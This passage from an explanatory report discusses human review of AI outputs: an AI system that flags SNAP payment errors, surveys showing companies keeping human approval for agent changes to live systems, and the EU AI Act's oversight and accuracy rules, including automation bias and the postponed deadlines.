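Another risk is that people review a flagged case only once. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system that flags likely errors in US food-assistance payments. People check the flagged cases, then review the others as usual. The results worsened more when people failed to correct flagged errors than when the AI failed to flag errors, because ordinary review could still find an unflagged error but nobody checked a flagged case again.

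### Companies are becoming more cautious

Some companies that had planned to drop human approval are keeping it. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said they allowed some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year. In August the share was 56%, including 32% that already allowed such changes. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

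The August survey had only 140 respondents, 16% of whom worked at organisations without autonomous agents. The two surveys also drew on different groups of self-selected readers and panel members, so they can't establish a trend across all companies. More of the August respondents made final decisions about buying AI, but that doesn't explain the fall, because the share also dropped among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

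VentureBeat didn't establish why respondents had become more cautious, but experience may be one reason. Of those who tested their AI systems before release, 61% had seen at least one system pass its tests and then cause a failure that affected customers in the past year.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. An agent that fixes software bugs would not normally count as high-risk.

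The law on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

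If two reviewers each caught 80% of errors independently, together they would catch 96%, and only 1% of the work in the earlier example would still be wrong. But two people who see the same plausible suggestion may both accept it. Knowing about automation bias may not prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting where it's used cause the bias. The evidence on effort and repeated approvals supports this criticism.

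Article 15 covers the system's own errors. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, consistent performance and as much resilience to faults as possible, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, but the law sets no minimum. Whether 75% is acceptable therefore depends on the system's purpose and risks.

Neither article applies yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules, partly because the technical standards that developers need weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that the EU already regulates.
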